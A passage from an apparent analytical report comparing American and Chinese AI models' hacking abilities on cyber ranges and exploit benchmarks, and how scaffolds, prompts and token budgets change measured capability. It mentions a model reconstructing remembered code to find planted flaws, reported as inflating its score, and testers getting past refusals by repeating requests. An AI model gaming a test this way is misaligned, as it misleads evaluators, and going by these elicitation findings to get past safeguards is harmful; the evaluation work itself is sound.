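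At $1.19 per attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro would match the $142 figure with a success rate of only 0.8%, or about one run in 120. Ten failed runs cannot rule out a rate that low. But the calculation assumes that every run has some chance of success. If DeepSeek cannot do one of the necessary steps, its success rate is zero and further attempts only add to the cost. Its low average makes this the more likely explanation, so $1.19 is best read as the price of an attempt at the early stages of an attack.

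### Failed attempts on a watched network

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. A real security team that notices a failed attack can remove the intruder, repair the flaw and warn other organisations, which leaves the attacker fewer chances to try again.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that every failed attempt has a probability d of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. An attempt can succeed, with probability p, or fail and raise the alarm, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of getting in before being shut out is

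p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that a failed attempt alerts defenders (d) | Model that succeeds 10% of the time | Model that succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 36% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 75% |
| 100% | 10% | 60% |

The detection rates are invented, since The Last Ones does not measure them, and defenders would also catch some attempts that were about to succeed. But the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Both models get in eventually if nobody is watching, and the more reliable model's advantage grows as defenders get better at noticing failures. If the American models kept their higher success rates on a guarded network, their advantage there would be larger than it is on The Last Ones for an attacker with unlimited attempts.

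A model can succeed reliably and still set off many alarms. Alarms have no consequences on The Last Ones, so a model's success there may depend on methods that any competent security team would spot. A slower model that set off fewer alarms could do better against such a team. Results from The Last Ones therefore cannot show which country's models would be more useful against a defended ministry.

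Failures matter less in other kinds of operation. A state that wants access to any hundred of a thousand weakly defended companies could get it with a success rate of 10%. It would lose little if some companies noticed and expelled the intruder, unless they warned the others. Kimi K3's single success is more worrying for such operations than its low average suggests. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that success that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

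The Last Ones is also easier than a real network because its designers built in a route to the target, though the model still has to find it.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network

By the spring of 2026, the best models were nearing the limits of The Last Ones, and UK AISI said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. On 1 December it published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no planted route to the target. UK AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del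 Reino Unido*.

The model has to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and automated endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each machine.

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. An infrastructure fault cut short one other GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI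 model from July, failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Every completed run succeeded, so the dollar figures are also typical costs per success. The times matter more than the costs, because a security team that needed a day to detect and stop an intruder would have interrupted the median GPT-6 Astra run but not the median GPT-6.2 Astra run.

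A misconfigured router in the simulated network helped the models by letting them reach internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing systems, though they still had no passwords. UK AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. No human or AI team responded to the attacks.

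Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Many organisations have nobody watching their systems at night, so a test without defenders is not so unrealistic for them.

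Zero Energy is the better guide to attacks on well-protected targets, but it can't yet be used to compare countries because the published results cover only three models from one American company, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models later. The best Chinese models in July struggled with The Last Ones, a much easier range, but those scores are poor evidence about a Chinese model released in December, since OpenAI's models went from failing every run to completing every run within a few months. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027, according to Diario TI.

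## Tests by developers and security companies

By the end of November 2026, at least six companies had published results on GLM-5.3's hacking ability. GLM-5.3 is slightly ahead of the best American models by Z.ai's headline figure. Anthropic found it almost level with Mythos Preview, while the security company Irregular found it far behind the newest American models. The Israeli firm A Security found it level with or ahead of every American model the firm tested. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the companies set different tasks and compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Each company also had a commercial reason to welcome its result.

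### Known flaws on CyberGym

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks built from known flaws in real software. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai listed a score of 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that nobody had independently verified the results. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, labels the same 83.8% "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The label suggests that a second model handled some of the requests, so the score may not reflect Anthropic's best model alone. GLM-5.3's lead is also only about ten tasks in a single run, which could easily be due to chance.

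In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, usually by crashing the program. This skill is useful against targets that have not installed a published fix. But an attacker looking for new flaws has no description to work from, and most crashes do not lead to a new flaw. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the paper that introduced CyberGym reports 759 crashes, from which manual checks confirmed nine new flaws.

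Z.ai's model card also includes two tests of exploit building, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitGym covers ordinary programs and the Linux kernel as well as V8.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 |
| Fable 5 (Mythos 5 in press reports) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
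| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

All six models score within eight points of each other on CyberGym, but on ExploitBench the best score is more than three times the worst. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the same problem in the spring's comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Models were scoring close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks then in use, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in building exploits.

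Z.ai had a financial reason to lead with its CyberGym result. It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January, and its shares had risen more than 2,000% by late June as GLM-5.2 drew attention, according to KrASIA. To its credit, Z.ai published the two less flattering results in the same table, and the ExploitBench score it reported is close to the one Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured.

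The scaffold can matter as much as the model on CyberGym. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where its older model GLM-5.1 had scored 68.7%. Tencent (2026) got 84.0% from GLM-5.1 with its own system, Atuin, in which a manager assigns work to specialised agents. The better scaffold brought GLM-5.1, which is two releases older, close to GLM-5.3's score. Tencent got the 84.0% after correcting its procedure, which had been giving the agents feedback from the patched version of each program.

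A better model adds less when the scaffold is strong. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports 84.8% with GLM-5.2, less than one point higher than with GLM-5.1. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, reports 93.6% for its system with GLM-5.2 and 95.0% with GLM-5.3. Both companies tested systems they had built, so their figures deserve some caution. Still, the differences between scaffolds are many times larger than the 0.7-point difference between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's model.

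In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), the code-scanning company Semgrep tested whether models can find flaws without a description of each one. The models searched real open-source code for places where a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. GLM-5.3 found 14% of these flaws, Kimi K3 found 24% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 59%. GLM-5.2 found 16%, slightly more than its successor, though Semgrep warned that results vary between runs and planned to repeat both tests. Opus 4.8 also found 14%, so the title is accurate, but that score was near the bottom of Semgrep's ranking.

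### Anthropic's exploit tests

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. Anthropic also used an internal benchmark, Binary Exploitation, in which a model succeeds if it takes full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports success rates of 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

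Both gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance, but the second test is too small to show that the models are equal. Success rates of 4% and 6% on 100 tasks would not be surprising even if Mythos Preview's true success rate were three times as high. The ExploitBench result is much better evidence that the models are nearly equal.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a malicious web page. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. These cases show that a skilled team can get serious results from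 these models, but they don't show how often that happens or whether the team would have done better with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has conflicting interests in how capable GLM-5.3 appears. It competes with Z.ai and, as Tom's Hardware points out, is considering a stock market listing, so it would normally benefit if a rival's model looked weak. But it also defends its restricted release of Mythos Preview, and a dangerous model that anyone can download strengthens its case. Anthropic's headline comparison was with Mythos Preview, its model from April. A comparison with the newer Mythos 5 would have made GLM-5.3 look further from the frontier.

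ExploitBench leaves testers little room to skew the results. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that software checks every flag, with no human or AI judge. For the higher levels, the software replays the exploit with the program's memory arranged in different ways, so an exploit that relies on a memorised address fails.

### Three measures on ExploitBench

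Reports on ExploitBench use three measures that are easy to confuse when given as percentages. The first is the share of capability flags captured, which gives credit for partial progress. The second is the number of flaws for which the model achieved arbitrary code execution at least once. The third is the number of attempts that produced a complete exploit.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
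|---|---|---|
| Share of capability flags | 57.2% (CAISI) | 54.4% (Z.ai), 52% (Japan), about 61% (CAISI) |
| Flaws with code execution at least once | 21 of 41, six attempts each (Cheng and colleagues) | 7 of 41, one attempt each (Japan) |
| Attempts with a complete exploit | 56 of 410 (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 (Anthropic) |

Mythos Preview scores 57%, 51% or 14% on this benchmark, depending on the measure. Anthropic found it almost level with GLM-5.3 when counting attempts for both, but someone who compared Mythos Preview's 51% with GLM-5.3's 12% would conclude that Mythos Preview was four times as good.

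The number of attempts explains most of the difference between 14% and 51%. If every attempt at every flaw had a 14% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in six attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.14)^6 ≈ 60%,

or about 24 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report 21. A slightly lower number is to be expected, because some flaws are harder than others and repeated successes on an easy flaw count only once.

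With one attempt per flaw, the number of flaws on which a model succeeds equals its number of successful attempts, so the Japanese result can be compared directly with Anthropic's. At Anthropic's rate of 12%, GLM-5.3 would be expected to succeed on about five of 41 flaws. It succeeded on seven in Japan, a difference well within chance. A government with no stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and Z.ai has roughly confirmed Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3.

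The share of flags also depends on how testers combine attempts. Z.ai gave the model three attempts at each flaw and counted every flag it captured in any of them. A model that captured flags 1 to 8 in one attempt and flags 1 to 6 and flag 9 in another would get credit for nine flags, although its best single attempt captured eight.

For a state, the number of flaws that a model can eventually exploit is usually the most informative measure. An agency can build and test an exploit on its own computers, where a failed attempt alerts nobody, so the success rate per attempt mainly affects the cost of building it. But the finished exploit needs to work the first time on the target's computer, and none of the three measures captures this well. Cheng and colleagues describe one flaw for which publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked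 almost every time.

### Level with April's best model in August

Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which agrees with CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months and one week later.

American developers had already released two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that outscore GLM-5.3 by more than 20 points on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own table. The label "Mythos-class" fairly describes what GLM-5.3 can do, but it does not mean that China had caught up with the United States.

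Parity may also be limited to V8. On ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks (17%) with a two-hour limit per task, counting only exploits of the intended flaw. Z.ai reports 105 of 869 (12%) for GLM-5.3 with the same nominal time limit. The two task sets differ slightly, and Z.ai doesn't say whether it excluded exploits that used a different flaw. If it included them, its result is better compared with Mythos Preview's total of 226 tasks, and the gap is wider. GLM-5.3 probably still fell somewhat short of April's best model on this broader set of software, so its lag would be longer than four months.

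ExploitGym's time limit also favours models that produce text quickly. Z.ai adjusted the times to typical speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. At these speeds, Kimi K3 needs almost six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 writes in two. It solved 70 tasks in six hours, so the gap is much smaller when both models write about the same amount of text. An agency that ran the models on its own hardware would get different speeds, and possibly a different ranking for a fixed time limit.

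### Irregular's attack scenarios

Irregular tests whether models can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks based on real incidents. A model must choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, moving from a compromised application to internal services and then across several machines.

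By comparison, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The tests were not identical, so the results are not strictly comparable. But even if GPT-6 Astra's ten scenarios were among GLM-5.3's 13 and it would have failed the other three, it would still have completed nine of 13, three times as many as GLM-5.3. Differences between the tests could explain the whole gap only if the American models' scenarios were much easier.

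Irregular has also changed scaffolds between tests. According to its *Model Evaluation*, Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own programming tool, with web search and up to 1,000 tool calls per run, and the model completed no scenario. Irregular compared it with two older OpenAI models that it had run in its own scaffold, so small differences between its results for different models may come from the setup.

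Results on this benchmark fit the pattern of a fairly steady lag and a growing gap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025 and that closed models began to complete scenarios in early 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, was the first open-weight model to complete one, around half a year after closed models had done so. By the time GLM-5.3 had completed three scenarios, the best closed models were completing nearly all of theirs.

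In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. An AI-assisted review of the transcripts found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This inflates the test score but adds little to a state's ability to find unknown flaws, because the remembered code would contain those flaws too. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it is not peculiar to Chinese ones.

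Of Irregular's tests, FrontierCyber comes closest to finding new flaws. It consists of open-ended research on real software, and neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a verified success. This result does not contradict Anthropic's sessions with GLM-5.3, a newer model that had experts working with it.

Irregular sells security work, so alarming results help advertise its services whether the model is Chinese or American. Irregular therefore has less reason than Z.ai or Anthropic to favour either country's models.

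### A Security's web application test

On 23 November, A Security published a test in which the Chinese models performed best. The test used software called ARENA to generate web applications with planted flaws and realistic defences, such as firewalls and limits on how many requests a visitor can make. The applications were new, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine reports that each model ran in the same four-agent system and worked through the same 100 leads in each of three runs.

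| Model | Flaws found per run | Flaws found at least once in three runs | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | not stated | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 100% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | 93% | $9.54 |

The other four models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most expensive, at $31.85 per confirmed flaw.

Among the top models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may have beaten GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by only one flaw per test environment. Each environment contained 14 flaws, so scores of 93% and 86% correspond to 13 and 12 flaws.

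The choice of American models matters more, because A Security tested none from Anthropic, whose models lead or nearly lead most of the other tests. So A Security's result does not show that the best Chinese models beat the best American ones, even at attacking web applications.

The system also gave every model leads to start from, so the test measured how well a model could follow up leads, not how well it could search an application from scratch. The agents could also consult an "advisor", whose configuration varied between runs. A Security sells this kind of AI security testing, so a result in which cheap models do excellent work inside its system is good publicity.

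Even so, the test undermines the idea of a single national ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first on it but scored 0% on Anthropic's binary exploitation test, which requires different skills. Attacking a web application often means finding input that the application should have checked but didn't, while binary exploitation requires precise control over a program's memory. A state that wanted to break into thousands of poorly maintained websites might do very well with DeepSeek's model, at less than a dollar per flaw, but the model would be a poor choice for building an exploit against a modern browser.

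The cost figures exclude the initial search for leads and the advisor, so a complete test would cost more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed from its assigned lead more often than any other model, on at least 4.5% of leads. This would probably be a problem for an intelligence agency that wants to stay unnoticed, though it might not matter to a criminal.

### 360's Chinese Mythos

In June, the Chinese security company 360 unveiled Tulongfeng, an AI tool that searches for software flaws. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called it the "Chinese Mythos" (TechRadar, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*). 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. Reuters could not independently verify these claims (Quartz, 2026).

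Zhou put Chinese models 20% to 30% behind American ones in basic ability and said that 360 makes up the difference by combining them with its own security knowledge, data on past flaws and automated tools. Tencent's result with GLM-5.1 shows that this approach can work for reproducing known flaws. There is less evidence that it works for developing exploits. When Cheng and colleagues wrote in May, only one model besides Mythos Preview had achieved code execution on ExploitBench. It had done so on two of 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary scaffold.

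Outsiders have checked some of 360's earlier claims about AI, with mixed results. SecurityWeek reports that 360 claimed to have discovered a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. The researcher Eugenio Benincasa considered 360's AI capabilities significant but not yet a match for Mythos. He thought they were closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws. 360 did not immediately respond when journalists asked about these claims in April, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

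That scrutiny came before Tulongfeng's launch, and no independent test of Tulongfeng itself appears to be public. Counts of the flaws a system has found are a poor substitute for such a test. Fasano and colleagues say that Mythos Preview helped defenders find more than 10,000, and Z.ai claims 2,436 across 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Such totals depend on how much code a company scans, how serious a flaw must be to count and who confirms it. They also don't show how many of the flaws the system could exploit, and the ability to exploit flaws is what set Mythos Preview apart in April. 360 could resolve much of the uncertainty about Tulongfeng by letting an outside tester run it on ExploitBench.

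## How testing methods change a model's measured capability

Zhou's claim that 360's tools make up for a weaker model is about elicitation. It matters when comparing countries if the elicitation gap is wider for one country's models than for the other's.

Early cyber tests greatly understated what models could do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. Meta had reported a 5% success rate on buffer overflows, a classic memory flaw, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with straightforward changes to the scaffold. On InterCode-CTF, a popular set of hacking puzzles, earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40%, and a team that spent five weeks on elicitation reached 92% with GPT-4o. Today's testers start from better scaffolds, so these gains are a poor guide to how much current scores understate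 capability.

### Prompts and hosting settings

A prompt can change a model's score without making the model more capable. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, in that order, and gives no help with the mathematics, so the lost marks probably came from how the model presented its answers. The five models in CAISI's results table were less than four points apart on each mathematics test, so this prompt alone could have changed their order.

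Capture-the-flag tasks are less prone to formatting problems because the answer is a short string, but prompts can still change how a model approaches a task. One entrant in a hacking competition that Petrov and Volkov organised spent 17 hours on his agent. Most of his prompt changes discouraged the model from guessing the flag, made it inspect the task before choosing a strategy, or recommended tools that were easier for it to use.

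Anyone who hosts an open-weight model has to choose its numerical precision. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory required but can make the output worse. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers.

Hosting mistakes are mainly a risk when testing Chinese models. Testers use closed American models through a service that the developer or its cloud partner has already configured, but they have to set up open-weight Chinese models themselves. The fault that spoiled Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 would be much less likely with a closed American model.

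### Scaffolds

The best recent test of scaffolds on hacking tasks comes from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes hacking agents. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, the company's alias2-mini, on 33 Cybench challenges in five scaffolds. They also ran four of the scaffolds in parallel, first without communication and then with a shared folder where the agents could exchange findings.

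| Scaffold | Challenges solved (of 33) | Commands run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 7 | 386 | $727 |
| GCAI | 10 | 9,734 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | 3,114 | $970 |
| Codex | 15 | 3,437 | $1,713 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 8,370 | $5,122 |
| Four scaffolds, no communication | 17 | 22,084 | $7,322 |
| Four scaffolds, shared findings | 19 | 17,666 | $5,480 |

The best single scaffolds solved about twice as many challenges as the worst. CAI ran only about 12 commands per challenge, so it probably stopped long before the model had tried every approach it could. The difference between solving 17 and 19 challenges could easily be due to chance, since each set-up had one try at each challenge. The test somewhat favoured GCAI, because its developers had refined it automatically on Cybench challenges.

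CAI had been the most successful AI entrant in both competitions that Petrov and Volkov describe. A scaffold's rank therefore depends on the model inside it, the tasks and the limits testers set, so it is hard to pick one scaffold that suits every model.

Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, ran those competitions in March 2025, offering $7,500 in prizes to see whether outsiders could get more out of AI than in-house testers. In the first, AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own older agent would solve about half, but that agent solved 14, and four others, including a second one from Palisade, each solved 19. The team behind CAI had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold and another entrant had spent 17, but both solved 19, so the test was too easy to show how much the extra work helped.

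The second competition had 62 harder challenges. CAI solved 20 and Palisade's better agent solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade's scaffold was not designed to do, so its score of five is a poor measure of its model's capability. Entrants chose their own models, so neither competition isolates the effect of the scaffold.

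A scaffold can also determine how long a model keeps working. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a live network in which GPT-5 did much better in a scaffold called ARTEMIS than in OpenAI's Codex. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, while the other scaffolds could not keep working for ten and mostly reported the kinds of flaws an automated scanner finds.

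It is less clear whether strong or weak models depend more on their scaffold. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) combined four scaffolds with three models. The choice of scaffold made a large difference to the two stronger models, while the weakest did badly in all four. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model because they expected a frontier model to solve the easier challenges in any scaffold. Both can be right, because a scaffold matters most on tasks that are within a model's reach but not easy for it, and those tasks differ from model to model.

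Official testers may miss some of these gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber capability from some models than pre-release tests had found. When GPT-5.2-Codex failed Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, Irregular said that other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's upper limit.

### Token budgets

A tight token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week's work would take billions. No model the institute tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

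In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular tested how larger budgets affect models' success on private hacking tasks. UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, the institute says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling.

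*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The threshold for "still improving" was low, a gain of one percentage point for a tenfold increase in budget, but the result means that the test did not establish any model's maximum performance.

Larger token budgets greatly increase estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. For the best models, UK AISI's estimate at 80% reliability rises from about two hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to UK AISI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that an independent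 study by Lyptus Research estimated a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

UK AISI says that newer models gain more from larger budgets, so tests with a small budget understate the frontier's lead. The size of the understatement depends on whether the lead is measured in hours or as a ratio. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours over the same increase in budget. The frontier's lead over that model grew from a little over one hour to ten hours, but the ratio between their horizons grew only from about 3 to 3.5.

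The national comparisons use much smaller budgets than these experiments, and the two institutes count tokens differently. CAISI's limit of one million weighted tokens for capture-the-flag tasks looks stricter than UK AISI's 2.5 million. But the scaffold sends the model much of its earlier work again at every step, so most of the tokens in a long run are repeated input. UK AISI's totals include all of it. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and receives 28.5 million, of which one million are new. CAISI's count is

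200,000 + 0.23 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 28,500,000 = 1,000,000.

A full count of the same run gives 28.7 million, more than 11 times UK AISI's limit. CAISI's budget can therefore be more generous, especially for models that take many short steps.

On ExploitBench, CAISI limits the model to 300 messages instead. This limit favours a model that does a lot in each message over one that runs a single command and waits for the result.

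None of these limits is realistic for a state. UK AISI's runs at up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an agency with an important target could afford to spend far more. As the budget for each run grows, the expected cost of a success falls at first, because short runs rarely succeed, and later rises, because runs that will never succeed continue for longer. An agency would choose a budget near the point where this cost is lowest, which differs between models.

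### More attempts and combinations of models

An agency can also divide its tokens among several short attempts instead of using them on one long one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two approaches on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The closest to hacking is TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. With the same total token budget, models solved 66% of its tasks in one long attempt and 72% in ten short ones. Newer models generally gained less from the split on all five benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts on TerminalBench. If the same is true of hacking tasks, larger budgets help the strongest models most and extra attempts help weaker ones most, so a tester's choice between them can widen or narrow the measured gap between states.

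National comparisons also test one model at a time, though an agency could use several. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten private scenarios based on flaws that he and his colleagues had found in real systems. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 were each weaker than Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but they succeeded on different scenarios. When he took the better of their two results on each scenario, the pair matched Opus 4.7.

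The pair had twice as many tokens as Opus 4.7, and Lebovic doesn't say how Opus 4.7 would have done with a second run. He defends the comparison on cost, since a full set of runs cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7. Ten scenarios are too few to establish that the pair was as good. But the general point is plausible, and *Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, supports it. SRLabs had four models search two codebases, and only two of 53 categories of flaw appeared in all four models' results, although it had not confirmed every finding.

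Combining models also weakens national rankings because an agency can mix American and Chinese models if it has access to both.

### Whether the same test is fair to both countries

CAISI and UK AISI both use versions of ReAct, a simple single-agent scaffold. Giving every model the same scaffold prevents testers from favouring particular models, but the scaffold can still suit some models better than others.

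*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) shows how this can happen. It compared three scaffolds across five American models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. Changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, a scaffold with several cooperating agents beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's or Google's. A test that used only ReAct would have understated the capability of Anthropic's models relative to the other two companies' models. The study included no Chinese models and no hacking tasks, so it cannot show which country gains from a common scaffold in the cyber tests.

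UK AISI gives no figure for how much its set-up underestimates open-weight models. Its research on large budgets covered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has probably learned more about how to run those models.

The available checks suggest that the disadvantage is small. GLM-5.2 still matched the same American models when UK AISI raised the budget twentyfold. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was only three points above CAISI's, and its score for GLM-5.3 was below CAISI's. Z.ai presumably knows best how to run its own models, so both of its scores should have been much higher than CAISI's if CAISI's set-up badly handicapped Chinese models.

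However, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) found that GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6 on ten scenarios, whereas both institutes found its successor, GLM-5.2, only about level with Opus 4.6. The scenarios may suit GLM models, or the institutes' tests may have missed some of these models' ability. Lebovic's results also put American models first, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ahead of GLM-5.1.

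Testers could try to remove the bias by finding the best scaffold, prompt and budget for each model, which would be closer to what a determined state would do. But the scores would then also reflect the testers' effort and skill with each model, and a government body could raise its own country's scores by giving those models more attention. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* therefore recommends comparing models with the same method over the same wide range of budgets, or explicitly accounting for any differences. It also acknowledges that a common method may not reveal every model's full ability.

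CAISI already compromises by combining a common scaffold with the settings each developer recommends. It could also publish two scores for each model, one from the common set-up and one after a fixed number of hours spent tuning the set-up to that model. Palisade's prize competitions are another way to get the second score, and the people doing the tuning would have no reason to favour either country.

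### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

If a model refuses a task, the score may record a failure even though the model could have done the work. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused tasks only occasionally, mainly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

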